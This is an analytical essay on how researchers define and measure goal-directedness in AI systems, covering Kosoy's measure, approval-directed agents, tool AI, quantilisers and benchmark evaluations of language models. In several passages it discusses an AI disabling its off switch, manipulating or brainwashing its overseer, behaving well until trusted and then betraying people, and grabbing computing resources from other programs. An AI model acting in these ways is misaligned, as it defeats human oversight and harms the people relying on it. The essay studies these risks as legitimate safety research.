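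The general version of the method has a deeper problem. If the devices include every possible program, one of them takes a utility function, computes the best action and outputs it. Adding this planning program to any goal account turns it into a device account, which is longer by the program's fixed length. The two accounts make identical predictions, and their probabilities differ only because of the decision not to count the planning program's length for agents.

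Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time, so a device that plans gets a lower prior probability. But agents' planning would carry no such penalty, and nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of each utility function twice, but there is no basis in a system's behaviour for choosing two over three. The grid experiments avoid the problem only because a device that sees one cell ahead can't plan.

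### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, whose review of Shah's post came up earlier, proposed a definition under which a policy has to pay for its own planning. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that, for every policy π′,

if E[U given π′, ζ] ≥ E[U given π, ζ], then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

Here ζ is a set of beliefs about how the world responds to actions. C measures complexity, combining the length of a program with the time and memory it uses. Time and memory count on a logarithmic scale, so searching through every possible n-bit answer adds about as much complexity as storing n bits. D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point, ζ₀, that favours simple worlds. Without D, one could explain any behaviour by supposing the agent believes something terrible will happen if it does anything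 else.

We choose a goal and some beliefs, then consider every policy that would achieve the goal at least as well as the one being scored if the beliefs were true. If the simplest of these policies is more complex than the goal and beliefs together, g is the difference. Suppose the goal and beliefs take 50 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 400. Then g is 350. Now suppose a robot makes a particular series of twitches that takes 400 bits to describe. A utility function that rewards exactly that series also takes about 400 bits, so g is close to zero. A thermostat would presumably also score low, because its rule is about as simple as its goal.

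Kosoy at first thought that program length alone couldn't support such a definition. "The best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a short description, so no policy could be much longer than its goal. Counting computation as well as length solves the problem, because finding the best policy can take far more computation than stating the goal. Kosoy later found that a version based on length alone also works, because no program can compute the standard starting point in that version.

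If two policies pursue the same goal with the same beliefs, the one with the higher score also achieves more expected utility. The measure therefore combines having a goal with being good at achieving it. A program that tries to win at chess but plays terribly has a low score, because some very simple policy would do as well. This is useful to someone worried about competent systems, but it doesn't show whether the bad player has the goal of winning. The score also depends on the complete policy, and no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a given task, so nobody can calculate the score directly for a real machine.

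### Goals and ignorance

All these proposals compare a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one, and people often don't have a good mechanical one. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests, in what he calls a somewhat cynical explanation, that people call something intelligent when they don't know how it gets its results with the means it has. They used to explain wind and rain by gods, and the complexity of living things by a designer. Someone who can name the weekday for any date seems very clever until he explains how he does it. Researchers likewise stop thinking of a technique as AI once they understand how it solves the problem.

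Understanding how something works sometimes makes talk of goals unnecessary, but not always. Belief in weather gods was presumably never much help in predicting rain, so science replaced a poor explanation with a good one. Shah points out that the theory of natural selection predicts how long an evolutionary change will take better than the idea of a designer does. But it can still be useful to ask what an organ is for. We may admire the man with the calendar trick less once he explains his method, but he is still trying to name the right weekday, and that goal remains a good explanation of what he says.

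In the toy case, a better explanation can make the goal unnecessary. Suppose an engineer opens up the object that moves in four directions and finds a mechanical rule that takes 40 bits to write, plus 0.1 bits per step to encode the object's moves. Her account becomes shorter than the goal account after 50 steps. After 100 steps, hers takes 50 bits and the goal account takes 70, which makes the odds about a million to one against the goal. The object still moves exactly as it did before she opened it. If "best explanation" means the best one a particular person has, the object was goal-directed for everybody until she found the rule, but if it means the best one there is, the earlier verdict was wrong.

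The Misspecified Goal argument depends on the second meaning, because a goal that people assume only for lack of a better explanation is a poor guide to new situations. But if the goal of fetching coffee predicts a robot's behaviour better than its engineers' mechanical accounts do, and has kept doing so in new surroundings, there is some support for the prediction that the robot will guard its off switch. The strength of that support depends on whether the robot has information about the switch and a means of protecting it, both of which the chess computer lacked.

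Someone who can't predict the robot at all can no longer argue that it will probably resist being switched off, but their ignorance is no reason to be confident that it won't.

Shah objected that many of his relatives talk about their laptops as though the machines were pursuing goals. This may be the best model available to someone without technical knowledge, but they still shouldn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez replied that the account also counts mice as goal-directed, and nobody should conclude that mice are dangerous, because the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. This answers the objection for mice, but a relative might model a laptop as a powerful optimiser, so it still matters whose model we use.

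Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, is the best-known warning. It played the part of a psychologist by looking for keywords in what a user typed and turning the user's words into a question. People quickly became emotionally attached to it, and Weizenbaum wrote that even a short exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A listener who wanted to understand the user would have noticed when a sentence made no sense, but ELIZA turned any sentence containing a keyword into a question.

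A goal-based explanation of ELIZA would compare badly with its code, which is short and predicts every reply. But its users didn't have the code, and they were talking to it rather than comparing explanations. People don't attribute minds to every machine so readily. When Marchesi and colleagues asked people to explain a humanoid robot's actions, participants slightly favoured mechanical explanations over mental ones. Conversation may encourage people to see goals more than watching a robot move does. Modern language models are a harder case than ELIZA because they talk far better and nobody has a short mechanical explanation of their behaviour.

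### Whether goals can be measured

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that doesn't require a competing mechanical explanation of the system's behaviour. On this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising that function. In their example, a mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right. A mouse that chooses at random gets the lowest score, and one that always makes the uniquely best choice gets the highest.

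Rajcic and Søgaard, who conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, test this measure by changing the example. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse searching hard looks the same as one wandering about. The salmon's dry stream raises the same problem. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so we can't tell from its movements whether it wanted to. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system is never goal-directed, in their sense, towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so the measure doesn't distinguish a mouse that lacks the goal from one that can't reach it.

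Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to show how quickly the calculations grow. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the other mouse expects the first to do. The measure assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't reason about it, and they argue that methods for handling several agents soon become too slow to use.

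They also doubt that anyone can identify a system's goal from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that systems can carry out the same goal in too many different ways for this approach to work, though they acknowledge that the classifiers they used may be at fault. Sorting points into two groups is also a weak example of a goal. Someone could presumably tell the networks apart easily by giving them points to sort, so the result shows that one method of inspecting internals failed where observing behaviour would have worked.

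Their most general objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, relief from hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Preferring simpler descriptions partly answers this. If adding "but not tomorrow" takes 10 bits, the longer description is better once it saves more than 10 bits in predicting the mouse's behaviour. But if the mouse has never faced a choice that would distinguish the two goals, simplicity alone favours the shorter description by about a thousand to one. That is a lot of confidence to have without evidence, particularly if the system could be dangerous.

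Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure describes how well somebody's model fits a system, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well. They don't object to researchers using the measures as practical tools, as long as they state their assumptions openly.

One can accept that the measure describes a fit and still think it describes something real. Dennett argues for this with a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars, and some of the dots are then flipped at random. Sending the frame one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits, since each position takes about 10. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the bars are still worth describing, because an efficient code for the errors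 needs only about 730 bits, plus a few for the bars, although listing all 225 positions would take over 2,000. If half the dots are wrong, the bars have disappeared and no code does better than 900 bits on average.

He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Human eyes pick out the bars at once. They would probably see nothing in the same data written as a string of hexadecimal digits, while a creature with different senses might find the pattern there and miss it in the picture. The pattern exists whether or not a particular observer notices it. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that we can understand people's learning about their environment as extracting real patterns from what they sense. That may help explain why people so often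 agree about what another person is trying to do.

The language of the description matters less than the choice of rival accounts. Fernandez points out that changing the programming language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed number of bits. If the goal in the toy case took 60 bits to write in another language, the two accounts would tie after 40 steps instead of 13.3. Observers using the two languages would disagree between those points and agree afterwards. In the example of the triangle that changed balloons, by contrast, leaving out accounts in which the agent switches goals reversed the conclusion.

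The philosopher McAllister notes that Dennett proposed two criteria for telling real patterns from spurious ones. One is economy of description, which the bit counts measure. The other is projectability, roughly whether the pattern still holds in cases nobody has looked at yet. Attributing a goal to an AI system might greatly shorten the record of everything it did in training without reliably predicting what it will do when someone tries to switch it off.

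Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the systems want. They accept that such simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI. Another problem would arise if a system treated something simulated, such as a switch, differently from the real thing.

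## Systems that plan for others or only for the short term

A system's goal is easiest to infer from its behaviour when the system keeps the same goal for a while. An assistant may search hard for good actions but take a new goal from its user each day. A route planner finds the best way to the airport but takes no action to get there. Researchers largely agree about how such systems work but disagree about whether they have goals.

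### Doing what someone else wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the *approval-directed agent* as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. He calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* writes Hugh's considered judgement of an action a as V(a), and compares the design with one that maximises a utility function U:

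- approval-directed: choose the action a with the highest expected V(a)
- goal-directed: choose the action a with the highest expected U(what happens after a)

The two rules lead to different actions when Arthur knows something that Hugh doesn't. In chess, for example, a goal-directed Arthur plays the strongest move it can find, while an approval-directed Arthur won't play a brilliant sacrifice if Hugh would never understand why it worked.

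The difference shrinks if Hugh rates actions sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a needless detour 0.995, because it does so little harm, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995 and Arthur takes it. But Hugh's ratings then contain much of the information about outcomes that a utility function would.

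Shah once argued that an agent like this has no goal of its own. If he pursues X, his assistant will pursue X too. If he then switches to Y and the assistant follows, the assistant was directed at whatever goal he has, rather than at X. He added a note to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* saying that agents whose goal-directed behaviour comes from looking at another agent are not goal-directed themselves.

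This test gives an odd result for Shah's own noughts-and-crosses example. He counted the searching program as goal-driven, but its aim changes whenever the rules change, so the reasoning about X and Y implies that it was only ever directed at whatever the rules reward.

The test also depends on what we count as the agent. A commenter pointed out that if developers train a network to imitate Shah while he pursues X and then stop training it, the network will probably keep pursuing X after he switches to Y. Shah said he was thinking of a system that keeps learning from him.

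Another commenter asked why "do what this other agent likes" would not count as a goal. One could also build an agent to do what is good for somebody, or whatever somebody will reward it for, and the commenter saw no clear reason to count only some of these. Excluding approval, the commenter thought, would add an artificial exception to a natural definition. Shah later replied that he broadly agreed and would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed", but he still thought it mattered whether an agent's goals are those of other agents.

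Whether an agent plans for someone else could matter for predicting what it will do. A commenter in a later discussion compared an assistant that wants its overseer to achieve her goals with a machine that wants a racing car to go as fast as possible. The assistant studies which foods she likes, and the machine studies how the engine responds to different fuels. The commenter thought the two seemed much alike, except that the assistant didn't appear to have troublesome instrumental subgoals, and Shah agreed.

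He had earlier cited the Off-Switch Game as a reason to expect this. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its owner would value a coffee at 10, and a 30 per cent chance that she would value it at −20 because her doctor has told her to give it up. Making the coffee at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits, and she switches it off whenever the coffee would be bad for her, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If the robot were certain that she wanted coffee, making it at once and waiting would both be worth 10, and even a small chance of her pressing the switch by mistake would give the robot a reason to disable the switch. In this model, pursuing its owner's goal makes the robot safer only while it is unsure what she wants and expects her to know better.

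There is a similar question about whether imitators are goal-directed. One argument is that a system that copies a goal-directed person in unfamiliar situations must reason in the same sort of way as she does, and so must be goal-directed too. A commenter answered that the two would still differ as they became more capable. A baker would get better at selling bread, while a system imitating the baker as she is today would get better at predicting what she would do, including which loaves she would burn. Shah added that an imitator would acquire resources in the ways it had seen the person acquire them. If it came across a new kind of resource and wasn't sure what she would do, it might gather more evidence first. He was assuming a system that can tell when it is unsure, and said that imitators built with the methods of the time would instead extrapolate in some way.

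According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky objects that a system predicting people might conclude that they take and approve whatever actions maximise expected utility, for some notion of utility. The system might then act on that generalisation, no longer following the people it learned from, and end up killing its users.

An approval-directed agent might also manipulate Hugh into approving. Issa Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, lists this among the reasons to suspect that such agents are goal-directed. Christiano replies that an agent that rates one action at a time doesn't search for a series of actions that would manipulate Hugh, so each step towards tricking him would need a high rating of its own. Rice notes that this reply depends on how much counts as a single action.

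Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (IDA is an AI training method), develops Abram Demski's distinction between two kinds of agent guided by the approval of a person, Hugh. An agent that maximises the approval Hugh will express later has a reason to brainwash him into approving of everything. An agent that judges each plan by what Hugh would think of it now gives the brainwashing plan a low score. Byrnes sees the second pattern in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he won't trick Hugh into thinking him honest, because the Hugh he imagines already disapproves of the trick.

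"Do what this person likes" can therefore describe a future event that an agent tries to bring about, or a standard that it applies to its plans. The commenter's objection to Shah is more convincing for an agent that pursues the future event. Byrnes doesn't know how to safely build one that applies the standard. Nobody could check every plan a machine considers, so the machine would need a learned substitute for Hugh, whose judgments might differ from his. The substitute also couldn't judge plans containing ideas that Hugh has never encountered.

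### Actions that begin with A

Shah's agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A doesn't get its aim from anyone else, but he doesn't count it as goal-directed either. The repair mentioned earlier was that a measure of goodness must not depend on labels. We can apply it here by renaming the actions, changing nothing else, and checking whether the agent still makes the same movements.

Suppose a cart can advance, retreat or stop. The letter-A agent makes it advance. If we translate the labels into German, they become *vorrücken*, *zurückweichen* and *anhalten*, and the cart stops. A cart trying to reach a charging point would move the same way in either language.

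The proposal works for this case, but it shouldn't exclude every goal about names. A plumber who calls his firm AAA Plumbing so that it comes first in the directory has a goal that depends on the letter A. His customers read the directory, whereas nothing outside the cart responds to its labels. The rule should therefore exclude only goals that depend on internal labels.

Even with this repair, the definition admits systems that seem just as aimless. For example, a cart might compare its possible movements and always pick the one that turns its left wheel furthest clockwise. Renaming the movements wouldn't change its choice, but neither would information about where it ends up, and it would keep turning the wheel against a wall until the motor burned out. The commenter who proposed the repair had asked for a counterexample, and this seems to be one.

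Requiring goals to be about outcomes in the outside world would exclude the cart, but it would also exclude many things people care about. Ngo thinks an agent's goals can involve any concept it has, including rules of conduct and its own thoughts. Someone determined never to lie has a goal about her own actions.

An approval-directed agent can also fail the renaming test. Hugh might rate "tidy up the accounts" higher than "delete last year's invoices", even if both phrases describe the same keystrokes. An engineer would probably still say that the agent seeks approval, and would call this a fault in how it does so.

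Shah's agent is harmless because it considers only its next action, and so has no reason to protect itself. If it wanted as many as possible of its actions over the next ten years to begin with the letter A, it would have the same reasons to protect itself as a robot that wants to twitch as many times as possible.

### Planning a route for somebody else

A route planner searches for results in the outside world but leaves someone else to bring them about. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces part of a 2012 critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that Google Maps is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He accepted that one could fit a utility function to it, as Shah later showed for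 any policy. He called such software a "tool" rather than an "agent". Yudkowsky's answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, discusses a much more powerful version under the names "planning Oracle" and "Google Maps AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

Shah used the example again when he replied to Kosoy's review of his post on coherence. He argued that a system can be good at planning without pursuing instrumental subgoals, and said that Google Maps is one. Such a system might find plans that lead to what its user wants when the user carries them out, but never seek power for itself.

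Kosoy answered that Google Maps isn't relevant because it works entirely within a model that people gave it. She was talking about systems that start with little information and build sophisticated models of the world for themselves. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. In any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world, instrumental subgoals such as gaining resources are useful.
2. A general planner with such a model will therefore find them useful.
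3. If the user can't understand its plan and follows it blindly, she is just an extension of the AI.
4. If she can understand the plan, she can review it and then let the AI carry it out.

She concluded that it makes little difference whether the person or the machine acts.

The first two steps convincingly describe what the plans will contain. A planner asked how to win an election will presumably suggest raising money. But the money goes to the candidate, which doesn't give the planner a reason to protect itself. Similarly, a printed route to the airport still works after the phone that produced it runs out of power. But a good plan for a ten-year campaign that needs fresh advice every week might include keeping the planner switched on. Kosoy's argument is stronger for long plans that need revising than for single journeys.

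She also seems right that following a plan blindly adds no safety. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique had made a similar point, and expected that most of the benefit of working with an advanced planner would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding.

The fourth step is weaker, because people can catch mistakes while carrying out a plan as well as when reviewing it beforehand. A driver who approved a route at home can still stop when she sees that the road leads into a river. She loses that check if she hands over the driving. Kosoy mentioned that a machine acting for itself would react faster, but this would also leave people less time to intervene.

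### The chess program that leaves other software alone

A chess program carries out its own moves, but its model of the world contains only a chess game. A commenter on Shah's post about coherence cited chess programs to argue against Omohundro, who had used a chess-playing AI as a motivating example. Chess programs had become better than any human and found plans that people couldn't, but the commenter knew of none that had shut down other programs on the computer to get more memory or processing time. To the commenter, a theory that couldn't explain this didn't seem very useful.

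The explanation seems to be the one that applied to Dennett's chess computer and its plug: no chess move shuts down another program. Another commenter nevertheless described how AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to guide its search through future moves, might learn to do it:

1. Searching through many lines of play uses a lot of memory.
2. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may stop a program to free some, and this may not be the program that used it up.
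3. If it stops a different program, AlphaZero has more memory and can search further.
4. The extra search makes AlphaZero's judgements more accurate and wins it more games.
5. Training therefore reinforces the habit of searching widely early in a game, until the memory runs out.

In this speculative scenario, AlphaZero would gain resources at the expense of other programs without having any information that they exist. The commenter granted that in some designs the network might not be able to distinguish the benefit from noise. But in a related case that had already occurred, an evolved noughts-and-crosses program learned to create a board so large that its competitors crashed trying to deal with it.

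These examples suggest why it is better to treat seeking power as a possible consequence of having a goal than as the definition of having one. The imagined AlphaZero gains resources without aiming at them, and an ordinary chess program gains none even though it aims at checkmate. Ngo points out that people might give an AI power, and that an AI might want power for its own sake. An AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people could also be very good at pursuing goals without ever seeking influence.

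The usual argument that goals lead agents to seek power, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, relies on instrumental subgoals. Ngo notes that such subgoals make an agent dangerous only if its final goals are large enough to benefit from them. Suppose a robot picks 100 apples a day but could spend ten days building a ladder and then pick 200 a day. Over H days it picks 100H apples without the ladder and 200(H − 10) with it, so the ladder is worth building only if H is greater than 20. A robot that wants only to pick as many apples as possible today won't build the ladder, however intelligent it is.

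Many ways of gaining power also require giving something up now for a later benefit, such as behaving well until people trust you enough that you can betray them. AI safety researchers therefore tend to treat far-sightedness as an important part of being goal-directed. Psychologists have much less reason to, because they want to know how a rat chooses and aren't worried about it gaining power. A rat can pass their devaluation test even though it presses the lever only for a pellet it will eat a few seconds later.

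Short-sighted systems can still be dangerous. Shah thought very powerful planning over a single day would probably be dangerous. A system that looks only one step ahead can also serve somebody else's long-term plans. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner discussed a training method that rewards each action partly for how sensible people think it is in the long run.

Short-term training doesn't guarantee a short-term goal either. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, often divides training into separate episodes, and Shah expected the resulting agents to pursue goals only within the current episode. A commenter questioned why an agent that had learned a goal would ignore chances to achieve it in later episodes. The reply was that an agent that spent a whole episode making money for the future would get no reward, so training would select against it. But this removes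 only agents whose long-term plans reduce their reward in the current episode. An agent with a goal for later episodes could still maximize its reward in this one, and so score as well as an agent without such a goal.

### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo proposed six abilities that together make a system goal-directed, each of which it can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
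- Planning: it considers many possible courses of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects over large distances and long periods.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

He regards the list as a starting point. He thinks a calculator probably has none of these abilities, and that a GPS navigator has some consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and perhaps a little of some of the others.

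People can agree about the facts and still reach different verdicts, as a rough scoring from 0 (little or none) to 2 (a lot) shows. Ngo doesn't assign numbers himself. The assistant in this example is approval-directed, and its user cares about the distant future.

| Criterion | Approval-directed assistant | Route planner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
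| Consequentialism | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scale | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flexibility | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 7 |

The assistant scores well on self-awareness because it has to predict how its user would judge its actions. It gets only 1 for planning and consequentialism because it compares single actions and considers outcomes only through the user's ratings. It also gets 1 for coherence, since the user may be inconsistent. The chess program searches far ahead and judges each line of play by how the game is likely to end, but its search is limited to the board.

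Someone who thinks having a goal is mainly about consistently choosing the best means to an end might count only planning, consequentialism and coherence. The chess program then comes first with 6 points, followed by the route planner with 4 and the assistant with 3. Someone who worries about what a system might do in the wider world might count only self-awareness, scale and flexibility. The assistant then comes first with 6 points, and the others get 1 each.

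Shah originally said that the assistant has no goal because its goal comes from someone else. None of the six criteria covers this reason. If we add a seventh criterion for having an aim that doesn't change with the user's, the assistant and the route planner score 0 on it and the chess program scores 2. The chess program and the assistant then both total 9.

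## Failure, inconsistency and how researchers rate real systems

Ngo's criteria describe how a system chooses what to do, so a system can do well on them and still usually fail. Suppose a child who learned chess last week wants to win but overlooks threats and loses to nearly everybody. Few people would conclude that she has no goal, although her play would score low on Kosoy's measure.

The difference between having a goal and being good at achieving it matters more now that researchers are trying to rate language models, which can do many things but fail in many ways.

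### The weak chess player

To tell whether the child is trying to win, we can give her a hint that makes up for some of the skill she lacks and see what she does with it. If a friend tells her that her queen is under attack, she moves it to safety, while someone who moves pieces at random carries on as before. Her results don't show that she is trying to win, because the random player would also lose every game.

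Skill also has more than one part. With a king and rook against a lone king, perfect play forces checkmate in at most 16 moves. Suppose Anna always succeeds but takes about 40 moves, just within the 50 after which her opponent could claim a draw. Ben finds the quickest checkmate whenever the other king is at the edge of the board, but he can't drive it there from the centre. Anna has a larger basin of attraction, in Flint's terms, because she succeeds from more positions, but Ben is more efficient in the positions where he succeeds.

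Neither kind of weakness gives us much reason to deny that a player wants to win. Orseau and colleagues' method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took a roundabout route to its balloon. For someone worried that a machine could get around its off switch, the number of obstacles it can overcome probably matters more than how directly it overcomes them. Efficiency matters too, because people have more time to stop a slow machine.

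### Choosing at random from the better options

A *quantiliser* is inefficient on purpose. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to an expected utility maximiser. It works like this:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in this situation and how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
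3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

The design is for cases where the utility function leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose such a program has 1,000 equally likely plans, and the two most profitable would crash the market.

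| How the program chooses | Plans it chooses from | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the base distribution (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 100 | 2% |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.01 | 10 | 20% |
| Maximiser | The best one | 100% |

A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the chance of a crash is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the program imitated people, however attractive the harmful plans look. The limit applies to each decision separately, so the overall risk grows with the number of decisions. If the chance of a crash is 2 per cent per decision, the chance of at least one crash in 50 decisions is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

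Quantilisers help test whether having a goal requires pursuing it efficiently. The two in the table rank the same plans by the same measure of profit and differ only in where they cut off the list. It seems more natural to say that both have the goal of making money and one pursues it harder than to say that changing q removes part of the goal. Hubinger's structural definition supports this, because both programs search for plans that score well. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would score the more selective program higher, because assuming that a program maximises profit predicts that program's choices better than the other's.

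As q approaches 1, though, the ranking affects the choice less and less, and at q = 1 it has no effect. Anyone who says that a quantiliser has a goal must either choose a value of q above which it has none or accept that the goal fades gradually. Even if a quantiliser has a goal, that is not enough for the Misspecified Goal argument. All the programs in the table that use the ranking have the same slightly wrong goal, but their chances of causing a crash on a given decision range from just over 0.2 per cent to 100 per cent.

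One critic thought quantilisers added little to the older idea of a perfect optimiser with a restriction on its output. Choosing from the top 1/1,024 of all strategies is roughly as selective as choosing the best strategy that ten bits can describe, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. The critic believed that MIRI's researchers had already considered such restrictions and found them unsatisfactory. The comparison works best when the base distribution covers all strategies evenly. If the distribution consists of things people actually do, most extreme strategies are very unlikely from the start.

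### Towers of blocks

To rate a real system in the way we rated the child, we need to know what it could have done if it had tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, attempted this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Everitt had also worked on the measure with MacDermott, and Shah is a co-author of the new paper. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a goal that somebody has given it. Their score compares three levels of performance:

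goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with the model's abilities − random)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Model A can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres but averages only 16, so it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Model B measures badly and can average at most 16. If it does average 16, it scores 1, even though its towers are no taller than A's, because it makes full use of its abilities.

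The experiments took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. A model could ask for a block's height as often as it liked, but each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. There were four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
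- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute: work out such a division and also build it, although a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: do the same without being told the heights.

To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues also gave it the parts of these tasks separately, for example estimating the height of one block. They ran each task and part 30 times for each number of blocks. They then simulated a model that made the same errors on the parts but combined the parts perfectly, and used its results as the best possible performance.

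Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built the towers without taking more. The towers were less equal than they could have been.

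No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored high on goal-directedness because they used nearly all the ability they had. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a division when told which one to build, yet did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

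Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it didn't do as well as it could have if it had measured as carefully as it did when measuring was the only task.

The method relies on models using their full ability on the separate parts. If a model were equally careless with a single block and with a whole tower, its carelessness would count as lack of ability and it would score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which seems plausible but could fail for a model that puts little effort into the parts because they are trivial. Poor planning could also look like lack of effort, although the models' plans in the logs were nearly always sound.

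A low score also does not show that a model has few goals. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing those aims at the expense of building the tower. Everitt and colleagues compare this with an animal saving energy. They measured only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions, whereas the Misspecified Goal argument is about goals nobody meant to give it.

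Looking inside a model can help explain why it failed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to reach a target in a grid with obstacles. It did worse as the grids became harder, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect. The researchers trained separate programs to read the model's internal states and found a rough map there, with the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If it walks into a dead end because the map is wrong, it could still be trying to reach the target, like a driver following an old road atlas.

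### Sixty things in order

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, noticed that many arguments about AI risk assume that more intelligent systems will pursue their goals more consistently. He thought people were remarkably inconsistent, even though they are the most intelligent animals. In 2023 he published a small survey to test the assumption.

Sohl-Dickstein's subjects were 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 in all. Five people, one of whom had also drawn up a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the subjects what he expected to find.

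Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reprint the instructions for ranking by coherence, which put the question in three ways:

- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals?
- How far is it from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, the things that one set of people ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones that the other set ranked as less coherent. AI models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superintelligent system would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly than many people feared, but he called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

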